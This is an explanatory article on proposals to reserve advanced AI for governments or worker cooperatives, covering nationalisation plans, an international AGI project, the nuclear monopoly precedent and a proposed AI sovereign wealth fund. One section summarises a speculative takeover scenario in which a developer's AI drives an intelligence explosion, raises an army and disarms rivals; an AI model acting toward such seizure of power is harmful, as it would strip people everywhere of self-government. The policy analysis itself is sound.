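# Restricting Advanced AI to Governments and Worker Cooperatives: Proposals, Law and Enforcement

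## What restricting AI by type of owner would mean

A restriction by type of owner allows or forbids an activity according to who owns the organisation doing it. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it would let only organisations answerable to voters or to their own workers develop or use the most powerful systems, and would exclude private companies. Governments and public agencies would qualify because voters can remove the people in charge of them. Worker cooperatives, which are firms owned by the people who work in them, would qualify because the workers can do the same. The idea rests on the complaint, made in *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024), that while the technology stays in private hands, citizens can only react to the companies' decisions or try to constrain them.

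Advanced AI, often called frontier AI, means general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. This includes the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but not a bank's fraud detector. Some proposals apply only to possible future systems, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual task that a person can, or superintelligence, which would surpass people at nearly all of them.

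### Who develops advanced AI

Today the rule would shut out nearly everyone who builds such systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies. Companies and universities jointly produced five more, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12, the Chinese company Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with seven. The twenty organisations on the list include a few public universities, such as Tsinghua and Illinois, but no worker cooperatives.

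These figures come from a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI. It includes models for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or heavy citation, so many of the 95 are not frontier models. Stanford HAI found that frontier development was narrowing to a small number of organisations. Universities produced most notable models until the mid-2010s, when developers learned that larger models trained on more data gave much better results. Few universities could afford to train such models.

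A national law also applies only within the country's borders. American organisations released 50 of the notable models of 2025, and Chinese organisations released 30. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models.

### What a rule could restrict

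"Developing or using" AI covers at least four activities, and a rule could apply to any of them.

To train a model, a developer passes enormous quantities of text, images or other data through specialised chips, while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model's weights. They are stored in a file that can be copied, so someone can hold the weights without having trained the model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute (the chips and data centres that do the calculating) can run the model, which means giving it inputs and getting answers back. Developers can also sell access to a model. Most customers never hold a copy of the weights and instead send requests over the internet to the developer's machines, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another.

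The effect of a law depends on which of these it restricts. A ban only on private training would let a company build a business on a finished model from a public laboratory. If the law banned only the sale of access, a company could still train a powerful model for its own use. A rule about access would also have little effect on open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights without buying access.

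Developers already choose among these arrangements. In 2025, access through an API was the most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 models in the Stanford count, and unrestricted open weights came second. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from models known only to a select group to models the public can download in full. It also warns against taking a developer's stated policy at face value. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later someone had leaked them and anyone could download a copy.

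Owning AI can involve more than owning weights and compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides AI into five layers: data, compute, models and their weights, knowledge (including tests for evaluating models) and energy. A cooperative might therefore own its model but rent every chip it runs on from a private company. Whether that cooperative controls advanced AI depends on what the company can switch off.

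### Two meanings of "licence"

Proposals of this kind use the word "licence" in two senses that have little to do with each other.

A government licence is permission from the state to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as running a pharmacy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft have proposed licensing developers of large models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects that a licence by its nature limits competition and enriches the firms that already hold one. A restriction by type of owner could also use licensing, but to exclude the big private developers that this scheme would have licensed.

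A copyright licence is permission from a rights holder to copy, change or use a work on stated terms. Furendal points out that nobody can own the mathematical and statistical methods that make up machine learning, but that a particular model such as GPT-4 is arguably OpenAI's property, which the company can license however it likes under current law. Rights holders can use the same power to issue copyfarleft licences, which allow commercial use by worker-owned and non-profit organisations but not by other companies.

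Government licences and copyright licences differ most in reach. A company that writes its own code and trains its own model from scratch would still need a government licence, but it needs no copyright permission from the developers of other models, however strict their terms. A copyright licence can be introduced sooner, because a single developer can attach one to a model without new legislation.

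### Owners, votes and control

Furendal distinguishes private ownership, where people or organisations outside the state hold the property rights, from collective ownership, where the state or another publicly controlled body holds them. The distinction is less clear in practice, because tax law already gives the state a claim on private profits and safety law already limits what owners may do with their factories. Ownership also does not settle who is in control. A small political elite can abuse "collective" property in an undemocratic state, and managers often hold the real power in a large listed company with thousands of shareholders.

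Worker cooperatives fit the distinction awkwardly because they are outside the state and the public at large does not control them. Furendal nevertheless counts support for them among the strategies for moving towards collective ownership, along with outright nationalisation and citizens' funds that hold company shares.

A cooperative differs from an ordinary company in how it allocates votes. Take a company with 100 workers whose founder holds 51% of the shares, each carrying one vote. The founder wins every ordinary shareholder vote, and the workers have no vote unless they own shares. If the firm becomes a worker cooperative with all 100 people, including the founder, as members, each has one vote and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. The founder's voting power falls from 51% to 1%, and putting more money into the firm will not raise it. *What is a Cooperative?*, from CICOPA, the international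 organisation for industrial and service cooperatives, gives the basic rule that members have an equal say whatever capital they contribute.

A founder can control a company while owning less than half of it, because some technology companies issue two classes of share, one with more votes than the other. If a company has 100 shares, and the founder holds ten with ten votes each while the other 90 carry one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, with a tenth of the shares. A government that bought 50 of the ordinary shares would own half the company but cast about 26% of the votes. Furendal's most extreme example of founder control is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive.

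A worker cooperative is one kind of cooperative. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, the movement's standard statement, defines a cooperative as a voluntary association of people who meet shared needs through a "jointly-owned and democratically-controlled enterprise". Its members may be shoppers, farmers or tenants. The Alliance's *World Declaration on Worker Cooperatives* (2005) adds that in a worker cooperative most workers should be members and most members should be workers, so a minority of employees can be without a vote. Members also do not vote on every decision. *Worker Cooperative Definition 2015* (2015), a proposed American definition, requires that worker-members elect a majority of the board, with one vote each.

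The 2005 declaration also requires worker cooperatives to be independent of the state. A rule restricting advanced AI to governments and worker cooperatives would therefore give it to two kinds of organisation that answer to different people. Citizens can vote out a government that runs a laboratory badly, but they have no vote in a cooperative of AI engineers and may have no more say over it than over Google.

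### Four things people call "democratising AI"

Much of this argument uses the slogan "democratising AI", which Furendal calls notoriously vague. Seger and colleagues found it used for four different aims: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Use and development both concern access, meaning who can work with a model and who can build or alter one. Ownership is not on their list, but this section treats it separately because shares can bring profits without control. For a rule about owners, the useful distinctions are between wide access, shared profits, shared ownership and shared decisions.

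A company could offer any of these without the others. It could give everyone a free app while its founder kept the profits and made all the decisions. It could sign the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold (for example, 1% of the world's economic output), and keep the same owners. Citizens could own shares through a public fund but have no votes. The company could also bind itself to let a citizens' assembly, made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, decide whether to release a model, without changing who owns its shares.

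Companies that promise to democratise AI usually mean giving people access to it. Microsoft, for example, spoke of making the technology "accessible to all". Researchers have used the term similarly. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites earlier work that set out affordability and accessibility as criteria for democratising AI.

Restricting AI by type of owner reduces access to it, but Seger and colleagues give a reason to think this need not be undemocratic. They argue that shared decisions come before the other aims, because wide access is only worth having if the people it affects want it. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could easily use to find new poisons. Few people would gain much from using it directly, so the public might reasonably prefer to let a designated user run it, perhaps under a licence, and to distribute the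 medicines widely. This is a good argument for letting a democratic process decide who gets access. It does not show that the designated user should be a public body or a cooperative, since a democratic process might just as well choose a licensed company.

### From regulation to prohibition

The main positions form a rough scale from mildest to strictest.

| Position | Private companies | Public bodies and worker cooperatives |
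|---|---|---|
| Regulation of private firms | May develop advanced AI if they follow the rules | Also may |
| Public option | May develop it, in competition with a public service | A public body provides its own service |
| Public shareholding | May develop it, with the public as part-owner | Also may |
| Exclusive development | May not | Some or all of them may |
| Ban for everyone | May not | May not |

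Existing AI law consists mostly of regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with international approaches up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state proposals had stalled, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law.

A public option is a publicly provided AI service that competes with private ones rather than replacing them. According to Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), public models and computing would give citizens a say in decisions that companies now make alone, such as whether to train on copyrighted work and who may use a model for policing. A public shareholding goes further by giving the public part ownership of the companies themselves, as the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders proposes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big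 A.I. Companies*.

Under exclusive development, only certain types of owner may build advanced AI at all, but versions of this rule differ in how much they take over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the United States government takes direct control of AGI development, without necessarily taking legal ownership of the companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for public ownership of the firms themselves. *Should we nationalize AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests banning private work on AGI and hiring the displaced researchers into a new federal agency. Another essay on that forum, *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, proposes giving a single international body the exclusive right to develop AGI and making it illegal for anyone else to pursue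 it, while leaving the great majority of AI research alone.

At the strict end, the type of owner again makes no difference. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who try. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 3 September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. That wording exempts neither federal laboratories nor cooperatives. The bill is much stricter than a restriction by type of owner, but in a way simpler, because nobody has to decide which organisations are democratic enough.

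A rule reserving advanced AI for governments and worker cooperatives would be a form of exclusive development. As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have passed such a rule or to have a pending bill for one. The closest academic proposal is *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who work in post-growth economics, a school that rejects rising national income as a goal for rich countries. They favour worker cooperatives and not-for-profit structures, and suggest converting the core AI laboratories to collective ownership. But they add that all of humanity has a stake in the technology, not only the companies' employees, and they take this as a strong argument for national or international development instead. They do not say how the two approaches should be combined.

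## The case for a government monopoly on the most powerful AI

Under a government monopoly, only public bodies could build the most powerful AI, so worker cooperatives would be excluded along with private companies. Supporters range from a philosopher who fears a world dictatorship to a left-wing journalist who wants to expropriate billionaires. They disagree about who should run the monopoly and what to pay the current owners, but most make a version of the same argument.

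### The argument

The case begins with the claim that whoever first has the most capable AI systems could overpower everyone else. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. A developer that built AGI could set it to work on AI research, producing better systems that would do the research faster and produce better systems still, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If the developer's lead grew large enough, it might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Whoever decided which instructions the systems followed would in effect govern the world. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts and how much one developer can do without outside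 suppliers.

Companies competing to build the most powerful AI have a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together, because a company that stops for six months to check whether its model is safe may lose to one that doesn't. A single developer has no domestic rival, so it can take the time to check.

Another argument concerns who would control the AI. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse described powerful AI as a private-sector activity with very little government oversight. Forethought objects that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. By default, a company's AGI would be under the control of its chief executive or its governance structure. If the governance structure had control, the chief executive might still outwit the board or collude with it. Even if the structure worked as intended, the largest shareholders would have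 authority over billions of people who never chose them.

Finally, advocates compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Governments already keep those weapons to themselves, and hardly anyone thinks even a well-run private company should own one. If advanced AI is comparably dangerous, advocates see no reason to treat it differently. Some industry leaders are sympathetic. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although Futurism reports that he did not think nationalisation very likely on the current trajectory.

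The case for a monopoly is much weaker if competitors can catch up within months, because being first then gives little advantage. Forethought's note also includes an argument against a monopoly. Forethought considers a private company the least likely of all possible developers to become a world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and take control by force if necessary, whereas no one has that power over a state project. Forethought still prefers government, partly because it expects the state to step in anyway, and a takeover during a crisis would be hasty and would leave out other countries.

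### A single national agency

The simplest version is the Effective Altruism Forum proposal to ban private AGI work and merge the researchers into one federal agency. Its safety argument is that the merged team would have everyone's talent and so be further ahead of its nearest competitor than any company is now. That lead would let it spend more of its time on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The agency would run its own research because the purpose is to put the researchers on the same side, not to police them.

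An American ban, however, would end only the race among American companies. The agency would still be competing with Chinese laboratories, and states can sabotage or attack each other in ways that companies seldom do. A government can also outspend any company, so the project might speed up the AI development it was supposed to make safer. Under the proposal, Washington would encourage other countries to pass the same ban, which partly addresses the foreign competition, but persuading them through diplomacy would be the hardest part.

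### Taking over the existing companies

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes about national security, wants the government to take over the existing AI companies. In an October 2026 column, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives when he left Anthropic. Outsiders cannot see inside the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction or using frightening talk to inflate a financial bubble. Ackerman thinks outsiders should not trust the owners in either case.

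There is a case for taking the technology out of private hands if the danger is real, but if the companies are exaggerating it, the obvious response is to prosecute them for fraud, and the public would gain little by acquiring an overvalued business. Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators would block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He presents this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is a hostile reading, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal.

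Many readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, and admitted that he had not known how much France paid for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He calls the issue a matter of sovereignty and names the Defense Production Act as the legal tool to use. Whether American law allows seizure without compensation is a separate question.

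That law dates from 1950, during the Korean War, and lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders first for goods and services that national security requires. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, explains how he would use it. AI executives have spent years telling Washington that their industry is vital to national security, and Ackerman argues that the government should act on that claim when the bubble bursts and they ask for a rescue. It could set contract prices so low that they barely differ from confiscation, put the companies into receivership and give the military operational control of the data centres. The owners would then have to go to court to recover their property.

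Forever Wars acknowledges that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation, because the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952 and Congress let the power to requisition property lapse a year later. It also concedes that it offers no full programme and that the idea has little political support. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, yet his plan would put their data centres under the Pentagon.

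*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite premise. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal. They also doubt that the big laboratories can make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress and paying civil-service salaries. The computing side would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

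This plan depends on a collapse that might never happen, and its supporters say they don't know when it would. Nationalising two important developers also wouldn't give the state a monopoly, because it would still face competition from the rest. Schneier and Sanders expect that researchers who dislike the pay could leave for any private laboratories that remain.

### A project shared by several democracies

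Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out the most detailed scheme and comes with a draft treaty. The scheme's two main aims are to give one project at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and to prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the world's chip supply depends on them. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy in.

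| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not clearly stated |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

Investors would receive profits in proportion to what they put in. Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal shares and half according to population. Countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member, could also buy access to some of the project's models and would receive a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

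Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that does the work, limiting the AI's goals, deploying a model and releasing its weights. To reach two thirds of all the equity, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, about what the other founders hold together.

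But companies can hold equity without votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone. The plan as MacAskill summarizes it prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. The draft treaty omits that condition, so the allies' veto could depend on how the project counts votes.

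The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have a switch to shut it down. The project would encrypt the weights so that six founders had to cooperate to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which gives each country a different point on a curve and sets the key as the point where the curve crosses an axis. Two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola. The project would choose a curve that any six points fix, while five reveal nothing about the key. However, ordinary computers need the unlocked weights to run a model, so the encryption helps less once a model is in use. The newsletter edition also acknowledges that Washington might refuse to let its allies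 switch off American data centres.

Private companies would keep a large role. The project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models, though members could vote to pass the commercial rights to a company. Outside the project, the ban would apply only to training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the figure for GPT-4 given by Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The treaty would permit a larger run if the project approved it and inspectors checked that the model was not learning to automate AI research, although the summary describes a ban on all outside frontier training. The project could move the threshold as developers learned to get more from each operation.

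This is closer to a public monopoly on ownership and permission than to a ban on private developers. Belfield also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would start with a pilot project and absorb the remaining private projects later. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

MacAskill says that many details of his plan must be wrong, that its membership is unjust to most of the world's population, and that bureaucracy could make the project slow or incompetent. He is also less sure than he was that the project is desirable at all. Forethought explains in the newsletter edition that he now thinks an intelligence explosion might be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment. Either would remove much of the reason for a monopoly.

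### Why Forethought looks to Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites, and it sold a commercial service that also mattered strategically. The paper argues that the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, don't fit well because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial rather than military or scientific.

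In the early 1960s the most likely alternative was a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite network, mainly for the profitable traffic between America and Europe. The US government also wanted to reach developing countries, partly to compete with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on a global system. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed the agreements that created Intelsat. It launched a satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

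Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

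Forethought draws several lessons from this. A dominant country may accept limits on its power if it gets allies, legitimacy and speed in return. A small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later, as Intelsat's founders did by signing interim terms. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill's treaty follows Intelsat in starting with interim terms, and requires a new settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Ownership also affected the technology. AT&T had been working on lower-orbit satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries better.

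The same history explains why Forethought prefers several governments to one. If a member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The members would all have to be democracies, partly because America would never accept a global vote, and partly because, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, which would control the most powerful technology in the world, the figure was still 31%.

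Forethought acknowledges that Intelsat differs from an AGI project. The American government had developed much of the satellite technology and owned all the rockets, but private companies own almost all AI chips. AGI would also have far greater military value, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. But the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, which gives allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964 and could also make them take longer to agree.

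### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

American law has already reserved a powerful technology for the state. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, enacted a year after Hiroshima, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Act gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Existing owners of such material lost title to it and received compensation. The Act also made it a crime to make atomic weapons without the Commission's authority, and the Commission itself could make them only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year.

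Congress still allowed some private activity under the monopoly. Contractors could run the Commission's plants under frequent inspection. Companies could mine uranium but needed a licence to transfer the mined ore. The Commission had to give universities and other researchers enough material for widespread independent work, but never enough for a weapon. After reporting to Congress and waiting ninety days, it could also license peaceful uses of atomic energy that didn't produce fissionable material. Uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run, so this condition kept private companies out of nuclear power.

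Secrecy was much stricter. Information about weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power was "restricted data" unless the Commission cleared it for publication. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI had to investigate researchers before they could see it, and Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material.

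By 1954 the reasons for such a complete monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, so there was less to keep secret. President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful nuclear technology abroad, and American manufacturers and electricity companies wanted to build reactors, partly at their own expense. The U.S. Congress therefore passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies own and operate reactors under licence but kept the nuclear material inside them under government ownership. Ten years later Congress allowed private ownership of the material too, though a provision of the 1964 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, preserved the government's existing powers to regulate it. The government's monopoly on commercial reactors had lasted eight years and its monopoly on the material eighteen, while its monopoly on nuclear weapons continues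 today.

The civilian Commission did not last either. Under Truman it held almost the whole weapons stockpile, but according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces gained custody of nearly all the weapons from Eisenhower's time onwards. The Commission was dissolved in 1974 and its work divided between regulatory and research bodies, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*.

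This history helps supporters of an AI monopoly because it shows that a government can own a dangerous technology and still let outsiders study it and contractors run it. OODA Loop, which opposes the idea, describes a proposal to copy that arrangement for AI, in which the federal government would own the infrastructure and private operators would run it. Frontier AI's dependence on large, visible facilities and very few suppliers also helps the case. Belfield notes that the nuclear-related goods under international export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. That advantage lasts only as long as capable models need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

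The comparison fails in other respects. The Commission could supply a user with less uranium than a bomb requires, and take it back if the user was careless. No similar threshold separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one, and a government cannot recall model weights that people have copied.

A government monopoly on AI would also have a different starting point. In 1946 Congress mostly moved property within the government, because the Manhattan Project had built the main plants with public money. There was no nuclear power industry to close and no customers to cut off. Advanced AI already has private owners, paying users and a large commercial market, and commercial demand helped end the government's monopoly on nuclear technology other than weapons. The same AI model can write advertisements and help plan a cyberattack, so a legislature could not easily license the civilian product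 and keep the military one for the state, as Congress did in 1954.

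## Public shareholdings and public AI services

Two milder proposals would leave private AI companies in business. One is a public shareholding large enough to give the government control, and the other is a public AI service for people who dislike the companies' terms. Supporters of both proposals agree with advocates of a monopoly that a few owners are making decisions for everyone, but they think the public can gain influence without closing private laboratories.

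Senator Bernie Sanders made the best-known case for a shareholding in a June 2026 op-ed, republished by his office. He argued that companies had trained their models on books, songs, journalism and computer code, mostly without asking or paying. He concluded that the public should share in the wealth, as Alaskans share in the proceeds of their state's oil. But Alaska owned the land the oil came from, whereas no government owns the world's writing. Much of it belongs to individual authors, many of whom live outside the United States and would get nothing from an American fund. His argument about control is stronger because it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. If AI will change everyone's life, everyone has a reason to want a vote in the companies that build it.

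### Which companies would pay

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced this idea in the U.S. Senate as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Republican control ends in January 2027, but the bill lapses with the current Congress then too, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

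The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company losing money could still owe the tax. The businesses covered are AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The Treasury would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year as training methods became more efficient.

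Sanders's op-ed named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but this definition also covers chipmakers, owners of large data centres and manufacturers of factory robots. It has no exception for worker cooperatives, so an incorporated cooperative with large enough sales would apparently owe the state half of its shares. The cooperative movement's declaration, however, requires worker cooperatives to be independent of the state.

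Companies that do both AI and other business would have 90 days to separate the two. The AI company could then do only AI business. It could not own shares in other kinds of business, lend to them, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them, and no company with other lines of business could own it. The split is meant to give the public half of the AI business without also giving it half of an online shop or an advertising agency.

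Ninety days is little time for a company like Google, which uses the same models and data centres for its search engine, email and advertising. Sanders admitted in the op-ed that such companies were "complicated". The bill is also unclear about what happens if a company misses the deadline. One clause postpones the tax until the split is complete, but the next imposes it at the deadline on the separated business, which might not exist yet.

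### How the government would get half

A company would pay the tax in newly created shares. If it had 100 shares, it would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The old owners would keep their 100 shares, but their stake would fall from 100% to 50%. The company would receive no money for the new shares, so a business worth $100 billion before the tax would still be worth about $100 billion, and the old owners' stake would fall to about $50 billion. Whether the Constitution allows such a tax is a separate question.

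The new shares would have to match the company's existing mix of share classes, which matters when a founder holds shares with extra votes. If a founder holds ten shares with ten votes each and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. The government would receive ten ten-vote shares and 90 one-vote shares, giving it 190 of 380 votes and reducing the founder's portion to 26%.

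The bill would also tax every later issue of shares, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. For each new share that a company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give another to the government. This would make raising money expensive. Suppose the company worth $100 billion, now half owned by the government, raises $10 billion from new investors, bringing its value to $110 billion. The government must still own half, so its holding rises from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold the $10 billion they paid for, which leaves the old owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. The company could borrow instead, but lenders want regular interest, which a developer that isn't yet profitable may struggle to pay.

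The government's stake in the company could also move away from 50%. The table starts with a company that had 100 shares before the tax.

| Situation | Private shares | Government shares | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The company underpays and owes the penalty | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| After the tax, the company buys back ten private shares | 90 | 100 | 52.6% |
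| After the tax, the fund sells five of its shares to private investors | 105 | 95 | 47.5% |

The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes two measures against tax avoidance. Customers would have to report AI purchases above $25 million to the tax authorities. A company that moved offshore would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

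### What half the votes can do

Shareholders normally decide by majority. If everyone votes, a government with 100 of 200 votes can block any motion, but it needs one more vote to pass a motion of its own.

In a large listed company, though, many small shareholders never vote, and American companies usually count only the shares voted on ordinary decisions. If the government held 100 of 200 shares and the owners of 20 others did not vote, it would cast 100 of 180 votes, or 56%, and would win. In a company with a few large investors who all vote, half the shares would give the government something closer to a veto.

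Executives, rather than shareholders, make most of the decisions that worry the public, such as whether to train or release a model. Executives answer to a board of directors, so a government veto over releases would depend on board seats. Sanders's op-ed promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill tells the fund's managers to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. Where each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, an owner with half the shares could fill the whole board if the other shareholders split their votes. The bill could therefore give the government a veto in one company and full control of another.

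The government's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if this reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so a director voting on a new data centre that would create jobs but burn a lot of gas would have no instruction on whether worker welfare or sustainability mattered more.

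### Who would cast the public's votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose its directors. The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists of candidates, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members representing labour, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would supply those for the vice-chair and for the experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and could not have worked for one in the previous two years or join one in the five years after leaving.

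The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the lists as bipartisan, but the minority party would write none of them. The bill would require consulting its senior committee members on five of the seven seats, but not on the chair or vice-chair. A party that held the White House and both houses of Congress could fill four seats with its own members, enough to decide how the fund voted in every large AI company in the country. The bill also sets no deadline for submitting the lists, so a congressional leader who disliked the fund could leave seats empty.

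Voters would have only distant influence over the AI companies. They elect a president and a Congress, whose leaders choose commissioners, who choose directors, who supervise the executives. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, which would help people judge it. It would also have to report each year on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but as drafted that report would cover nobody, because another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards.

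The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", wording taken from the law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the same protection for FTC commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 because they did not fit the administration's priorities. The Court held that the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power, so that they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

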